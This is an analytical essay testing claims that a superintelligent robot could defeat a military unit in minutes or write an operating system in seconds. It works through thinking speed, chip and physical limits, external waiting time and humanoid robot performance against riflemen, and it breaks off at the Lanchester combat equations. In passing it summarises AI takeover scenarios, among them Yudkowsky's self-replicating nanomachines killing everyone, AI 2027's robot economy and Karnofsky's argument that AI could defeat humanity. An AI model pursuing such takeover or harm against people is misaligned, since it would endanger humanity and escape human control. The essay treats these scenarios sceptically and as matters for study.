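# Could a superintelligent robot defeat a military unit in minutes or write an operating system in seconds?

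## What the claims say and what they leave out

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. The literature on it goes back about sixty years and mostly concerns whether people could build such a machine, how soon, and whether they could control it. To convey how far it might surpass humans, writers and speakers often describe a feat and say how quickly the machine would do it. Two typical examples are a superintelligent robot that defeats a military unit in minutes and a superintelligent program that writes an operating system in seconds. A military unit is any organised body of soldiers, here mainly a platoon (about 30 to 40 people) or a battalion (several hundred). An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it.

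Both claims are illustrations. "Minutes" and "seconds" here mean "absurdly fast", and people who use such figures seldom calculate them. We can't confidently name who first made this exact pair of claims. They could still be true, but there is no calculation to check, so anyone who wants to know has to supply one.

### Where the durations come from

The statistician Irving John Good started this line of thought in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In the passage that the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* quotes, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that humans would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough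 to tell them how to control it. Good gave no timescale, so his argument is consistent with an explosion that lasts an afternoon or one that lasts forty years.

Later writers took a rate of improvement from elsewhere. Scientific American, retelling Good's idea, cites AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. By playing itself millions of times, it improved as much in days as a human would in a lifetime. That duration is real, but it comes from a game with few rules, where every trial runs inside a computer.

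Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the vocabulary more exact in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

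For speed superintelligence, the time a task takes can be calculated by dividing the time a human would need by *s*, the number of times faster than a human the machine thinks. Bostrom wrote that at *s* = 10,000, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is correct, since ten hours of reading becomes 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon becomes 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years of thinking round the clock. "An operating system in seconds" looks like a claim of this kind with the value of *s* missing. The robot claim is harder to classify because the robot's advantage would presumably lie in better tactics as well as faster ones, and no formula converts "vastly smarter" into minutes.

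Values of *s* are much lower when a writer has to describe a machine that runs on a particular stock of chips. Language models read and write in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and the chips can produce only so many tokens a second. Their owner can use them to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this tradeoff in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his scenario, automated researchers go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times if their owner runs "only" a million of them.

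*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a similar speedup. It follows agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps and can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. By September 2027 in the story, a fictional company runs some 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each does a year of work in a week. That would be extraordinary, but it is still far slower than writing an operating system in seconds.

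In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than human ones, "if not millions or billions". They base the lower figure on hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. If matching the work of each neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the transistors are still 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what is physically possible and add that they are not predicting how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take. They do not estimate how long any task would take.

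Some texts do describe progress on a scale of seconds. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction loosely based on Bostrom's book, describes an AI that at first makes forty breakthroughs in AI research a year, or one every nine days, and becomes 10% faster with each. If it starts on January 1, it is making a breakthrough every second by late on March 29.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The second breakthrough takes 8.2 days, the third takes 7.4, and at that rate infinitely many fit into about 99 days. But to get down to one second, the machine needs around 140 breakthroughs in a row, each giving the same 10% speedup, with nothing to wait for except its own thinking. If each breakthrough is instead 10% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and the machine keeps making one every nine days. The claim of a breakthrough every second therefore depends on assuming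 that each one makes the next 10% faster. The FAQ presents this feedback loop only as a possibility to worry about.

Other durations are plot details in a story. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, an American system takes over national defence on 27 May 2030. Its Chinese counterpart responds "within 12 hours", and advanced technology is in ruins within hours of that. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives an argument and reaches a much more careful conclusion, that scenarios in which AI systems become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks "remain within the range of plausibility". This is partly because nobody has a useful lower bound on how long it would take to reach superhuman ability, which is a good reason not to rule out a short time but little reason to expect one.

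### What a chatbot's number is worth

More recently, such figures have also come from online videos in which a presenter asks a chatbot about the future, gives its answers a synthetic face and voice, and intercuts them with clips of scientists. Digital Engine, a YouTube channel with 581,000 followers according to the social-media tracker LunarCrush, makes videos this way. The title of a July 2023 video refers to a "GPT-5 AI spy" that shows how it can destroy the US in a day, but the description credits GPT-4, and GPT-5 was still two years away. In a 2025 transcript, reposted as *AI Researchers Must Get Complete Control Over AIs' Rapid Intellectual Progress*, Google's Gemini gives an 80% chance of human extinction if researchers fail to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. xAI's Grok gives 65%. The claims about the robot and the operating system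 would fit in a video like this, but it is only a guess that they came from one.

The channel told viewers in 2022, "We never change the AI's words." Even if that is true, the presenter still chooses the question, how often to ask it, and which answer to broadcast. A language model generates its answer token by token to fit the text so far, so a request for a duration will usually produce one, whether or not it is based on any calculation. The training text of these models very probably includes the essays and scenarios described above, along with a great deal of fiction. A chatbot's answer of "minutes" may therefore repeat what people wrote, in which case it is not independent evidence.

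*There's No I in AI* (2026) includes a trick question from a mathematics exam about how long 60 players would take to play Beethoven's Ninth Symphony if 120 players take 40 minutes. ChatGPT wrongly answered 80 minutes. The model's version and the date are unknown, so the error doesn't show how current systems would perform. But the claim that a robot could write an operating system in seconds can rest on the same mistake of dividing a duration by some quantity without checking whether the duration depends on it.

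Researchers have measured how well models predict their own success, which is close to measuring how reliable these numbers are. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found every model they tested overconfident. Most of the models still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, so their estimates carried some information. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they progressed.

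AI agents can greatly overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents finished a task and then estimated how likely they were to have succeeded. Gemini's estimate was 77%, but its real success rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting made the estimates more accurate but did not fully correct them.

These experiments concern tasks that the model has just tried or is about to try, so its answers can soon be checked. A question about a machine that does not exist allows no such check, and it is hard to see why a model would do better there. The evidence is limited, though, because overconfidence about one's own coding is not the same error as exaggerating what a future robot could do, and a chatbot's figure might happen to be right. It makes sense to ask how the figure was worked out, including which unit, what value of *s* and how much code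 it is based on. A number with no steps behind it is worth very little, but if the steps hold up, it doesn't matter that a chatbot wrote them.

### What a test has to fix

Both claims are too vague to be true or false. For each main detail they leave open, the table gives one interpretation that makes the feat easy and one that makes it hard.

| Open question | Easy reading | Hard reading |
|---|---|---|
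| Which unit? | A platoon | A battalion |
| With what weapons? | Rifles | Anti-armour missiles, drones, artillery on call |
| How spread out? | Everyone in one building | Small groups across several kilometres |
| With what warning? | None, at night | Dug in and expecting the attack |
| What counts as defeat? | The unit gives up its task | Every soldier is dead or a prisoner |
| Which software? | A small system that starts up | A rival to Linux or Windows |
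| What counts as writing it? | The code exists | The code runs, on real machines, with other people's programs |

On the easiest reading, both claims are true but uninteresting. One large bomb can defeat a platoon sleeping in a single building in less than a second, with no real intelligence involved. A laptop can copy a complete operating system in seconds, so a test of writing one has to exclude copying, including cases where a model reproduces code from its training data. Operating systems also vary widely in complexity. The core of an operating system is the kernel, which controls memory, processor and devices, and a student's kernel may do little more than start, print a line and wait. Two people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it could write "an operating system in seconds" if one is thinking of a student's kernel and the other of Windows.

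The claim also doesn't specify what the robot includes. It may be one body with whatever it can carry, or the visible part of a system that also commands drones and breaks into radios. Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity relies on very large numbers of AI systems, so it lends little support to the claim about a lone robot. *Superintelligence FAQ* considers the objection that a human alone among lions, with no raw materials for building anything, would be torn to pieces, however clever. It replies that a superintelligence could draw on all of human civilisation by manipulating people and using their technology. That is a fair answer to whether one superintelligence could be dangerous, but it undermines the claim of victory "in minutes", because persuading people and building things take time.

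### When the clock starts

The answer depends most on when one starts counting. Yudkowsky gave the clearest example in a February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, which the newsletter Smoking Robot quotes. In his scenario, everybody on Earth falls over dead "in the same second", a couple of days after a superintelligence releases microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight. Before that, the superintelligence had to design the machines and get somebody or something to build the first ones. The attack takes a second if one counts only the deaths, a couple of days if one counts from the release, and longer if one includes the design and construction.

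In his September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo also describes a period of preparation, in which AI systems build a robot economy that gives them a military advantage. A battle after that might well be short, but calling it a victory in minutes leaves out the time spent building the factories.

Software takes just as much preparation, though it is less visible. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a list of claimed AI milestones, includes a bootable prototype operating system that one engineer and more than 1,000 subagents reportedly built in eight days from an empty folder. But the model had already gone through a long training run on code that people had written over decades. Including that training in the total seems harsh, since nobody adds a programmer's schooling to the time a program took. Work on the particular task should count, however, so a machine that spends a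 month on a design and four seconds printing the code has taken a month to write the operating system.

It is probably fairest to start timing when the machine receives the order and stop when the result passes a test fixed in advance. At the start, the machine has its general training but has done no work on this particular unit or program. This method measures wall-clock time, the time that actually passes, which is easy to confuse with the time horizon, a common figure in AI research. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. A model with an eight-hour horizon can do jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, but it may need ten minutes or two days to do them.

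Wall-clock time consists of thinking time, which a larger *s* shortens, and external time, *E*, which faster thinking does not shorten. External time includes a robot crossing a field, a compiler turning source code into a program that can run, or a test that must run for a fixed period.

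## The argument from faster thinking

The best argument for both claims is that a machine could think so fast that its thinking took almost no time. Electronic parts work far faster than the parts of a brain. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres and about 200 million metres a second in computer wiring, which is two million times faster. Transistors switch about ten million times as often as the fastest neurons fire. If it took ten switching operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine made of transistors could think a million times faster than a person.

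At *s* = 1,000,000, a subjective year (a year as the mind experiences it) passes in about 32 seconds, and one second of real time holds about 11.6 subjective days. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that such a mind does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is right if the day lasts 8.8 hours. Ten seconds would give the mind some 2,800 hours of thought, more than a full-time programmer works in a year, which makes writing an operating system in seconds sound much less far-fetched.

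The least certain number is the ten operations per spike. *If Anyone Builds It* allows a thousand, which brings *s* back down to 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thousand by counting only the operations that have to happen one after another. A neuron may need far more computation in total, but extra transistors can do the rest in parallel, which is how brains do most of their work. But the argument is only about what hardware could do with the right program, and nobody has yet written a program that does everything a brain does.

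### Physical limits and the limits of chips

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a physical minimum called the Landauer limit. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch one element, a few thousand times more. Takahashi also estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that each would use at least 10⁻¹⁸ joules on conventional hardware. A mind a million times faster than a brain would then need at least 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also says that today's computers are very far from the physical limits, but adds that engineering difficulties may stop progress well before it reaches them.

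The speed of light is a tighter limit. People take roughly a tenth of a second to respond to something they see. At *s* = 1,000,000 that becomes 100 nanoseconds, and light travels 30 metres in that time. If the response takes a hundred sequential steps and a signal must cross the whole machine at each one, the machine can be at most 30 centimetres wide. At *s* = 10,000 it could be 30 metres wide and fill a building. The real limit is looser because not every step has to cross the whole machine, but a mind at *s* = 1,000,000 could not spread across a large data centre and still react as a whole at full speed.

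Present chips fall far short of either limit. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, explained why an AI doesn't complete a billion steps of thought a second on a chip that ticks a billion times a second. On Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI at the start of the decade, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 if the chip is to work near full capacity. A typical model does around 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second. Erdil equates this to about 20 words a second, compared with one for a quick typist.

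Even at the 4.5-microsecond minimum, the same model could not exceed about 1,100 tokens a second. Newer chips are faster, but a machine that typed a million times faster than a person would have to produce a million words a second. Adding chips mostly allows more copies of the model to run, rather than making each copy faster, because each token in a train of thought depends on the ones before it.

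An engineer who works on such hardware replied to Erdil that dedicated chips could close the gap. A machine with a separate multiplying unit for every connection in a model of GPT-3's size would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the A100's successor, and could run one or two million times faster than a brain. Erdil answered that for a much larger network, with 10¹⁵ connections, a single chip of this kind would cover two square kilometres. The speed of light would then limit it to about 300,000 cycles a second, only 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer proposed splitting the work among thousands of chips but doubted that anyone would build such a machine, since slower, shared hardware earns more money.

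Such a machine would also need a lot of power. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, running an emulated mind twice as fast takes about twice the computing power. Erdil assumes that one H100, which draws 700 watts, does roughly as much arithmetic as a brain, so a mind running a million times faster would draw 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that a brain does at least 100,000 times more arithmetic than Erdil assumes, and that computers were about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than brains. On their estimate of efficiency, running a 20-watt brain a million times faster would take two million megawatts, more than half the electricity the world generates. That is almost 3,000 times the first figure, mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain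 does.

The laws of physics allow a lot to happen within seconds. Light could circle the Earth seven times in one second, and 10 kilowatts is not much power. Today's chips rule out a mind sped up a million-fold, but no one knows how long that will remain true. We can still assume that speedup and consider what it would achieve.

### Time that thinking does not shorten

Let *W* be the thinking time a task would take at human speed. If the thinking and the waiting come one after the other, the total wall-clock time *T* is

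*T* = *W*/*s* + *E*

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a task needs eight days of thinking and one hour of external time. Thinking a million times faster cuts the eight days to 0.7 seconds, but the task still takes just over an hour. At human speed it takes 193 hours, so even infinitely fast thought could make it only 193 times faster.

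| Speed-up factor *s* | *E* = 0 | *E* = 1 minute | *E* = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 h 50 min | 3 h 51 min | 4 h 50 min |
| 10,000 | 1 min 9 s | 2 min 9 s | 1 h 1 min 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 s | 1 min 0.7 s | 1 h 0.7 s |

At *s* = 50, the thinking speed in *AI 2027*, thinking still takes up most of the time, so a faster mind would help a lot. At *s* = 10,000, when *E* is an hour, making the mind another hundred times faster saves only about 68 seconds. *T* can never be smaller than *E*, so anyone who says that a task will take seconds is also saying that its external time is a matter of seconds.

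The formula is a little too strict when a machine can think while it waits, because some of *W*/*s* then overlaps with *E*. This does not shorten *E*. Tests that run at the same time count only once, so *E* is the length of the longest chain of waits in which each must finish before the next can start.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this form of argument. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. They conclude that a civilisation whose members think a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

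Bostrom writes that to a mind at *s* = 10,000, a friend's dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours. For a fall of one metre, which takes 0.45 seconds, the figure is only about 75 subjective minutes. At *s* = 1,000,000 the fall would seem to last five days, but the mind still couldn't save the cup unless it already had a hand within reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, mentions two ways for a fast mind to cope with such a slow world, which are to be very tiny or to be virtual. Being virtual is possible for a program but not for a robot that has to beat soldiers.

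### What extra speed buys

Speed can also improve decisions. Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, considers an agent that acts in an environment. If both run faster by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, and without an outside clock there is no net effect. If only the environment runs faster, the agent receives more information between actions, like an office worker whose slow colleagues begin to answer promptly. If only the agent runs faster, it has longer to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought, so by its own clock its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Hutter thinks there might be a limit to how much an agent can do with limited information, though he finds this case less clear than the others.

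Faster thinking would help more with writing an operating system than with defeating a military unit. A programmer works largely with other software, such as compilers and tests, and faster computers can speed up much of it along with the mind. Nobody can speed up the mud, weather or armed people on a battlefield. If a mind a million times faster than a human's watched a soldier through a camera taking 60 pictures a second, it would wait more than four and a half subjective hours for each new picture.

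Speed may also be useless to a mind that lacks the ability in question. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) borrows an idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has run the experiment. He adds that a dog might learn to play decently if it had thousands of years to train, and that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, can't recognise live speech but could if it ran fast enough. The processor is a poor analogy for the dog, because it would be running a speech program that somebody had already written. Hutter makes the same point, that extra computing power improves decisions only if the algorithm uses it well. But Walsh's argument does little to refute the two claims, because they concern a machine that is already superintelligent.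 Walsh was arguing only against a runaway intelligence explosion, and he predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away.

Walsh notes that intelligence may have a limit, which need not be far above the human level. Hutter's examples show how such a limit could arise. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over a careful child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would mean searching every line of play to the end, so players can keep getting better without ever reaching it. Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all the environments it might face, also has a maximum that no real computer can reach. He doubts that humans are close to it but can't rule it out.

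Yampolskiy accepts that there are limits but argues that they may be too far away to matter. That is plausible for intelligence in general, but a particular task sets its own limit on performance, which can be low. A robot standing in the open in front of thirty rifles may lose even if it makes the best possible move.

Walsh's last argument concerns problems that quickly become too hard for any computer as they get larger. If each additional item in a planning problem doubles the work, a planner running a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time, because a million is about 2²⁰. Yampolskiy replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving impossible problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Both are right, and Walsh concedes that in practice programs find good approximate answers to many problems of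 this kind. Still, a million times the speed does not necessarily give a million times the foresight. Takahashi expects that when agents compete to predict each other, the benefit generally grows only with the logarithm of computing power.

### How far ahead a machine could see

Some predictions fail for lack of information, and then even unlimited computing power doesn't help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper by Kaj Sotala, quotes a 2016 argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast reaches further ahead, and that reducing it takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence argued that forecasts are useless beyond some horizon, and that this limits intelligence itself. Weather forecasters run into this problem because they have a limited number of measurements and every error in them grows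 with time, and thinking faster would not give them more measurements.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", had no special expertise in most of the questions, yet they outdid professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. After a year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. If some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others mostly by reasoning better, a superintelligence could presumably forecast further still. However, the questions were about matters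 such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and success on them is weak evidence that a superintelligence could predict where a soldier will run in the next five seconds.

Sotala's review of research on human experts also raises a difficulty for very fast minds, because people develop real expertise only where feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, tend to be good at their jobs, while intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether they were right, tend to be bad at theirs. However fast a robot thinks, it must wait for feedback from the outside world, and that wait is part of *E*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, put warfare in the same class as poker, where skill reliably improves the odds but a lot of uncertainty remains. On that view, a very fast robot should win more often than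 a slow one, but it would not necessarily win in minutes.

### Reasoning in place of experiments

A mind with thinking time to spare can look for a plan that involves less waiting, so *E* may shrink, though how much is disputed. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay in the form of a story, Yudkowsky made perhaps the boldest claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

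titotal, a blogger who investigated the claim, quotes it in full, and the full version is more careful. Relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. An apple falls about two centimetres in the time a webcam takes to record three frames, and over that distance the two theories disagree by less than the width of an atom. No webcam could show which was right, so the superintelligence would have to get better data from somewhere.

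Yudkowsky and Soares defend a more moderate position in *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that a fast thinker could find the answer in old observations, run many quick and unreliable tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Their example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so they think a careful thinker had no need to wait for the eclipse. Reasoning could replace an experiment in this case because astronomers had already spent many decades tracking Mercury. An AI inherits such records, but they reduce *E* only for the questions they answer.

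Their other historical case is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and finished two years early because its scientists kept finding ways around the bottlenecks. Minds thinking 10,000 times faster would surely have saved more than two years, but that is far from showing that they could have finished in seconds.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 essay written against Yudkowsky, argues that new technology takes decades of trial and error however clever the designer is. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine in 45, but both relied on decades of earlier work. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic one. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before robots could replace humans in its supply chain. But these historical figures add *W* and *E* together. They include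 years people spent thinking, raising money or working on something else, so we can't use them to work out how long the experiments alone would have taken.

The essay reproduces a comment about factories that is better evidence. Turning raw materials into finished chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks, even when all the machinery is in place. The commenter can imagine a superintelligence reducing that to ten weeks, or perhaps one, but expects physical limits to remain. Redesigning the machines would also take time.

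Simulation might avoid some of this waiting. According to Takahashi, a simulation can run faster than the real thing when the underlying physics is known and the question is how known parts behave together. But when the question is about the properties of the parts themselves, the simulation has to work at a finer level of detail than the phenomenon, so it generally runs slower.

Protein research partly supports both sides. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, couldn't handle complexes of several proteins. Later versions can, but AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

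Robots already learn some of their movements in simulators, because the mechanics of a leg are well known. But a simulator can't supply the position of every soldier in a particular platoon, so the robot has to go and find that out.

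## Physical limits on one robot fighting a unit

To defeat a platoon, a robot must cross the ground between the soldiers, avoid or survive their fire, and disable them before they disable it. These actions take external time, the *E* in *T* = *W*/*s* + *E*, so we can estimate how long the fight would take even if we assume the robot thinks infinitely fast. The estimates below assume thirty soldiers with rifles who can see the robot coming.

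### Crossing the ground

If the soldiers are about ten metres apart, a path past all of them is roughly 300 metres long. A robot running at 10 metres a second (m/s) covers it in 30 seconds, and one running at 3.3 m/s takes about 90 seconds. For a battalion, the path might be five kilometres, which takes more than eight minutes at 10 m/s and 25 minutes at 3.3 m/s.

Those times assume that the robot never stops. If it instead stops beside each soldier, speeding up and braking at 1 g (the acceleration of a falling object), each ten-metre leg takes two seconds and the full 300 metres takes a minute. A robot that fires from a distance does not need to reach each soldier, but the soldiers can fire back.

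Humanoid robots only recently became this fast. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026), faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Three days later the best time was down to 8.86 seconds (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). The same model, Tiangong Ultra, won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026). A year earlier the winning robot had needed 88 seconds (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026).

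Some speeds that companies announce deserve more caution. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree filmed its H1 robot at 10.1 m/s but warned that the speed meter might be inaccurate, according to Global Times' *Unitree's H1 robot hits 10 m/s sprint speed*. Unitree had also removed the robot's head and other parts to save weight, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint*.

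The lower speed comes from the G1, a smaller Unitree robot that many laboratories use. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) ran one at up to 3.3 m/s with a controller that they also used to avoid obstacles outdoors. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster peak of 6 m/s for the G1 in field tests. Nobody has published a robot's speed over broken ground under fire, but it would presumably be well below its speed on a running track.

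### Dodging bullets

A bullet travelling at 900 m/s covers 300 metres in a third of a second. However fast it thinks, a robot that starts from rest and accelerates sideways at a rate *a* moves only ½*at*² in a time *t*. At 1 g, that is about half a metre before the bullet arrives, or 6 centimetres if the bullet is fired from 100 metres away.

| Distance | Bullet's flight time | Sideways movement at 1 g | Sideways movement at 0.18 g |
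|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.33 s | 54 cm | 10 cm |
| 200 m | 0.22 s | 24 cm | 4 cm |
| 100 m | 0.11 s | 6 cm | 1 cm |

If the robot's body is half a metre wide and the soldier aims at the middle, the robot has to move about 25 centimetres to dodge the bullet. Accelerating at 1 g, it can move that far in time only if the soldier is a little over 200 metres away or farther.

The calculation also assumes that the robot detects the shot at once. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, fitted a G1 with a camera that took 15 pictures a second, enough to follow a running lane. A bullet travels 60 metres between two pictures. A better sensor would shorten the delay, but even a perfect one would not change the distances in the table.

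Stronger motors would not help much, because the robot's feet have to push against the ground. On level ground, friction limits the sideways push to roughly the robot's weight on a dry track, and to less on mud or gravel, so 1 g is a generous estimate of sideways acceleration for anything that runs on feet. Moving 25 centimetres in time to dodge a shot fired from 100 metres away would take about 4 g, and the feet would slip long before that.

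Existing robots fall well short of 1 g of sideways acceleration. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a 1.8-metre humanoid and tested its cornering in simulation. At 6.5 m/s its tightest turn had a radius of 24.2 metres, which is a sideways acceleration of 0.18 g, the figure used in the last column of the table. At 5.5 m/s the robot leaned a little over 25 degrees into a turn, which would balance about 0.5 g. These results are for steady running, and a robot that planned a sudden sidestep might do better.

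A clever robot would change direction unpredictably before a soldier fired, so the soldier would have to guess where it was going. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see. In that time plus the bullet's flight time, the robot could move 1.4 metres if the soldier was 300 metres away, or almost half a metre at 100 metres. This could work well against one rifle, but it works less well against thirty, because soldiers who fire at slightly different places don't all have to guess right. Swerving also uses some of the robot's grip, leaving less for running towards the soldiers.

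### Power and heat

A fight that lasts a few minutes doesn't need much stored energy. The manufacturer UBTECH says full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). If fighting used energy ten times as fast as ordinary work, a two-hour battery would still last 12 minutes.

Delivering the energy quickly is harder. A 70-kilogram robot running at 10 m/s has a kinetic energy of 3,500 joules, about a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour. But to keep accelerating at 1 g at that speed, its motors must deliver almost 7 kilowatts. According to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), manufacturers' figures for peak torque (turning force) often describe bursts of less than half a second. The motors would overheat if they sustained that torque. A motor's main source of heat grows with the square of its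 torque, so doubling the torque quadruples that heat.

Overheating quickly became a problem for the G1 robot that Inami and colleagues entered in three races at the Beijing games. In early runs, its overheating protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, and it fell over. The team added metal plates to carry heat away, trained the robot to run with less torque at the hips, and programmed it to slow down when its motor electronics reached 120 °C. It then ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds. Even so, the electronics went from 52 °C to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and the robot began to slow down shortly before the finish.

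High temperatures also weaken a motor. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes this in a four-legged robot at top speed. As the motors heat up, their resistance rises and they produce less torque from the same current. Eventually they have no torque to spare, and the robot can no longer push hard enough against the ground to keep its balance.

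Better software can greatly delay overheating. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) loaded a four-legged Unitree robot with 5 kilograms and walked it at 1 m/s. With an ordinary learned controller, it overheated after 19 minutes. They then trained a second controller in simulation, using a model of how heat flows between the robot's motors and penalising any gait that would eventually overheat the hottest joints. With that controller, the same type of robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out.

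A superintelligence could presumably find improvements like this, so today's robots are physically capable of more than they now do. But sprinting may have less room for improvement than walking. Huang and colleagues timed a lightened version of their robot at 7.14 m/s over 100 metres, and at top speed its hips and knees were using about 99% of the available torque. It would need different motors to go much faster.

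Engineers have solved parts of the heat problem. The arm described in *RAIPAL* (2026) can sustain most of the loads that a human arm can, for about as long. The top three robots in Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 had liquid cooling, according to The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026). The winner finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, although the rules allowed robots to change batteries on the way. A well-cooled robot could therefore run hard for several minutes, long enough for the fight.

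### One against thirty

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently devised equations for how two forces wear each other down. Suppose *R* robots fight *N* soldiers. Each robot disables soldiers at a rate *a*, and each soldier disables robots at a rate *b*:

d*N*/d*t* = −*aR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bN*

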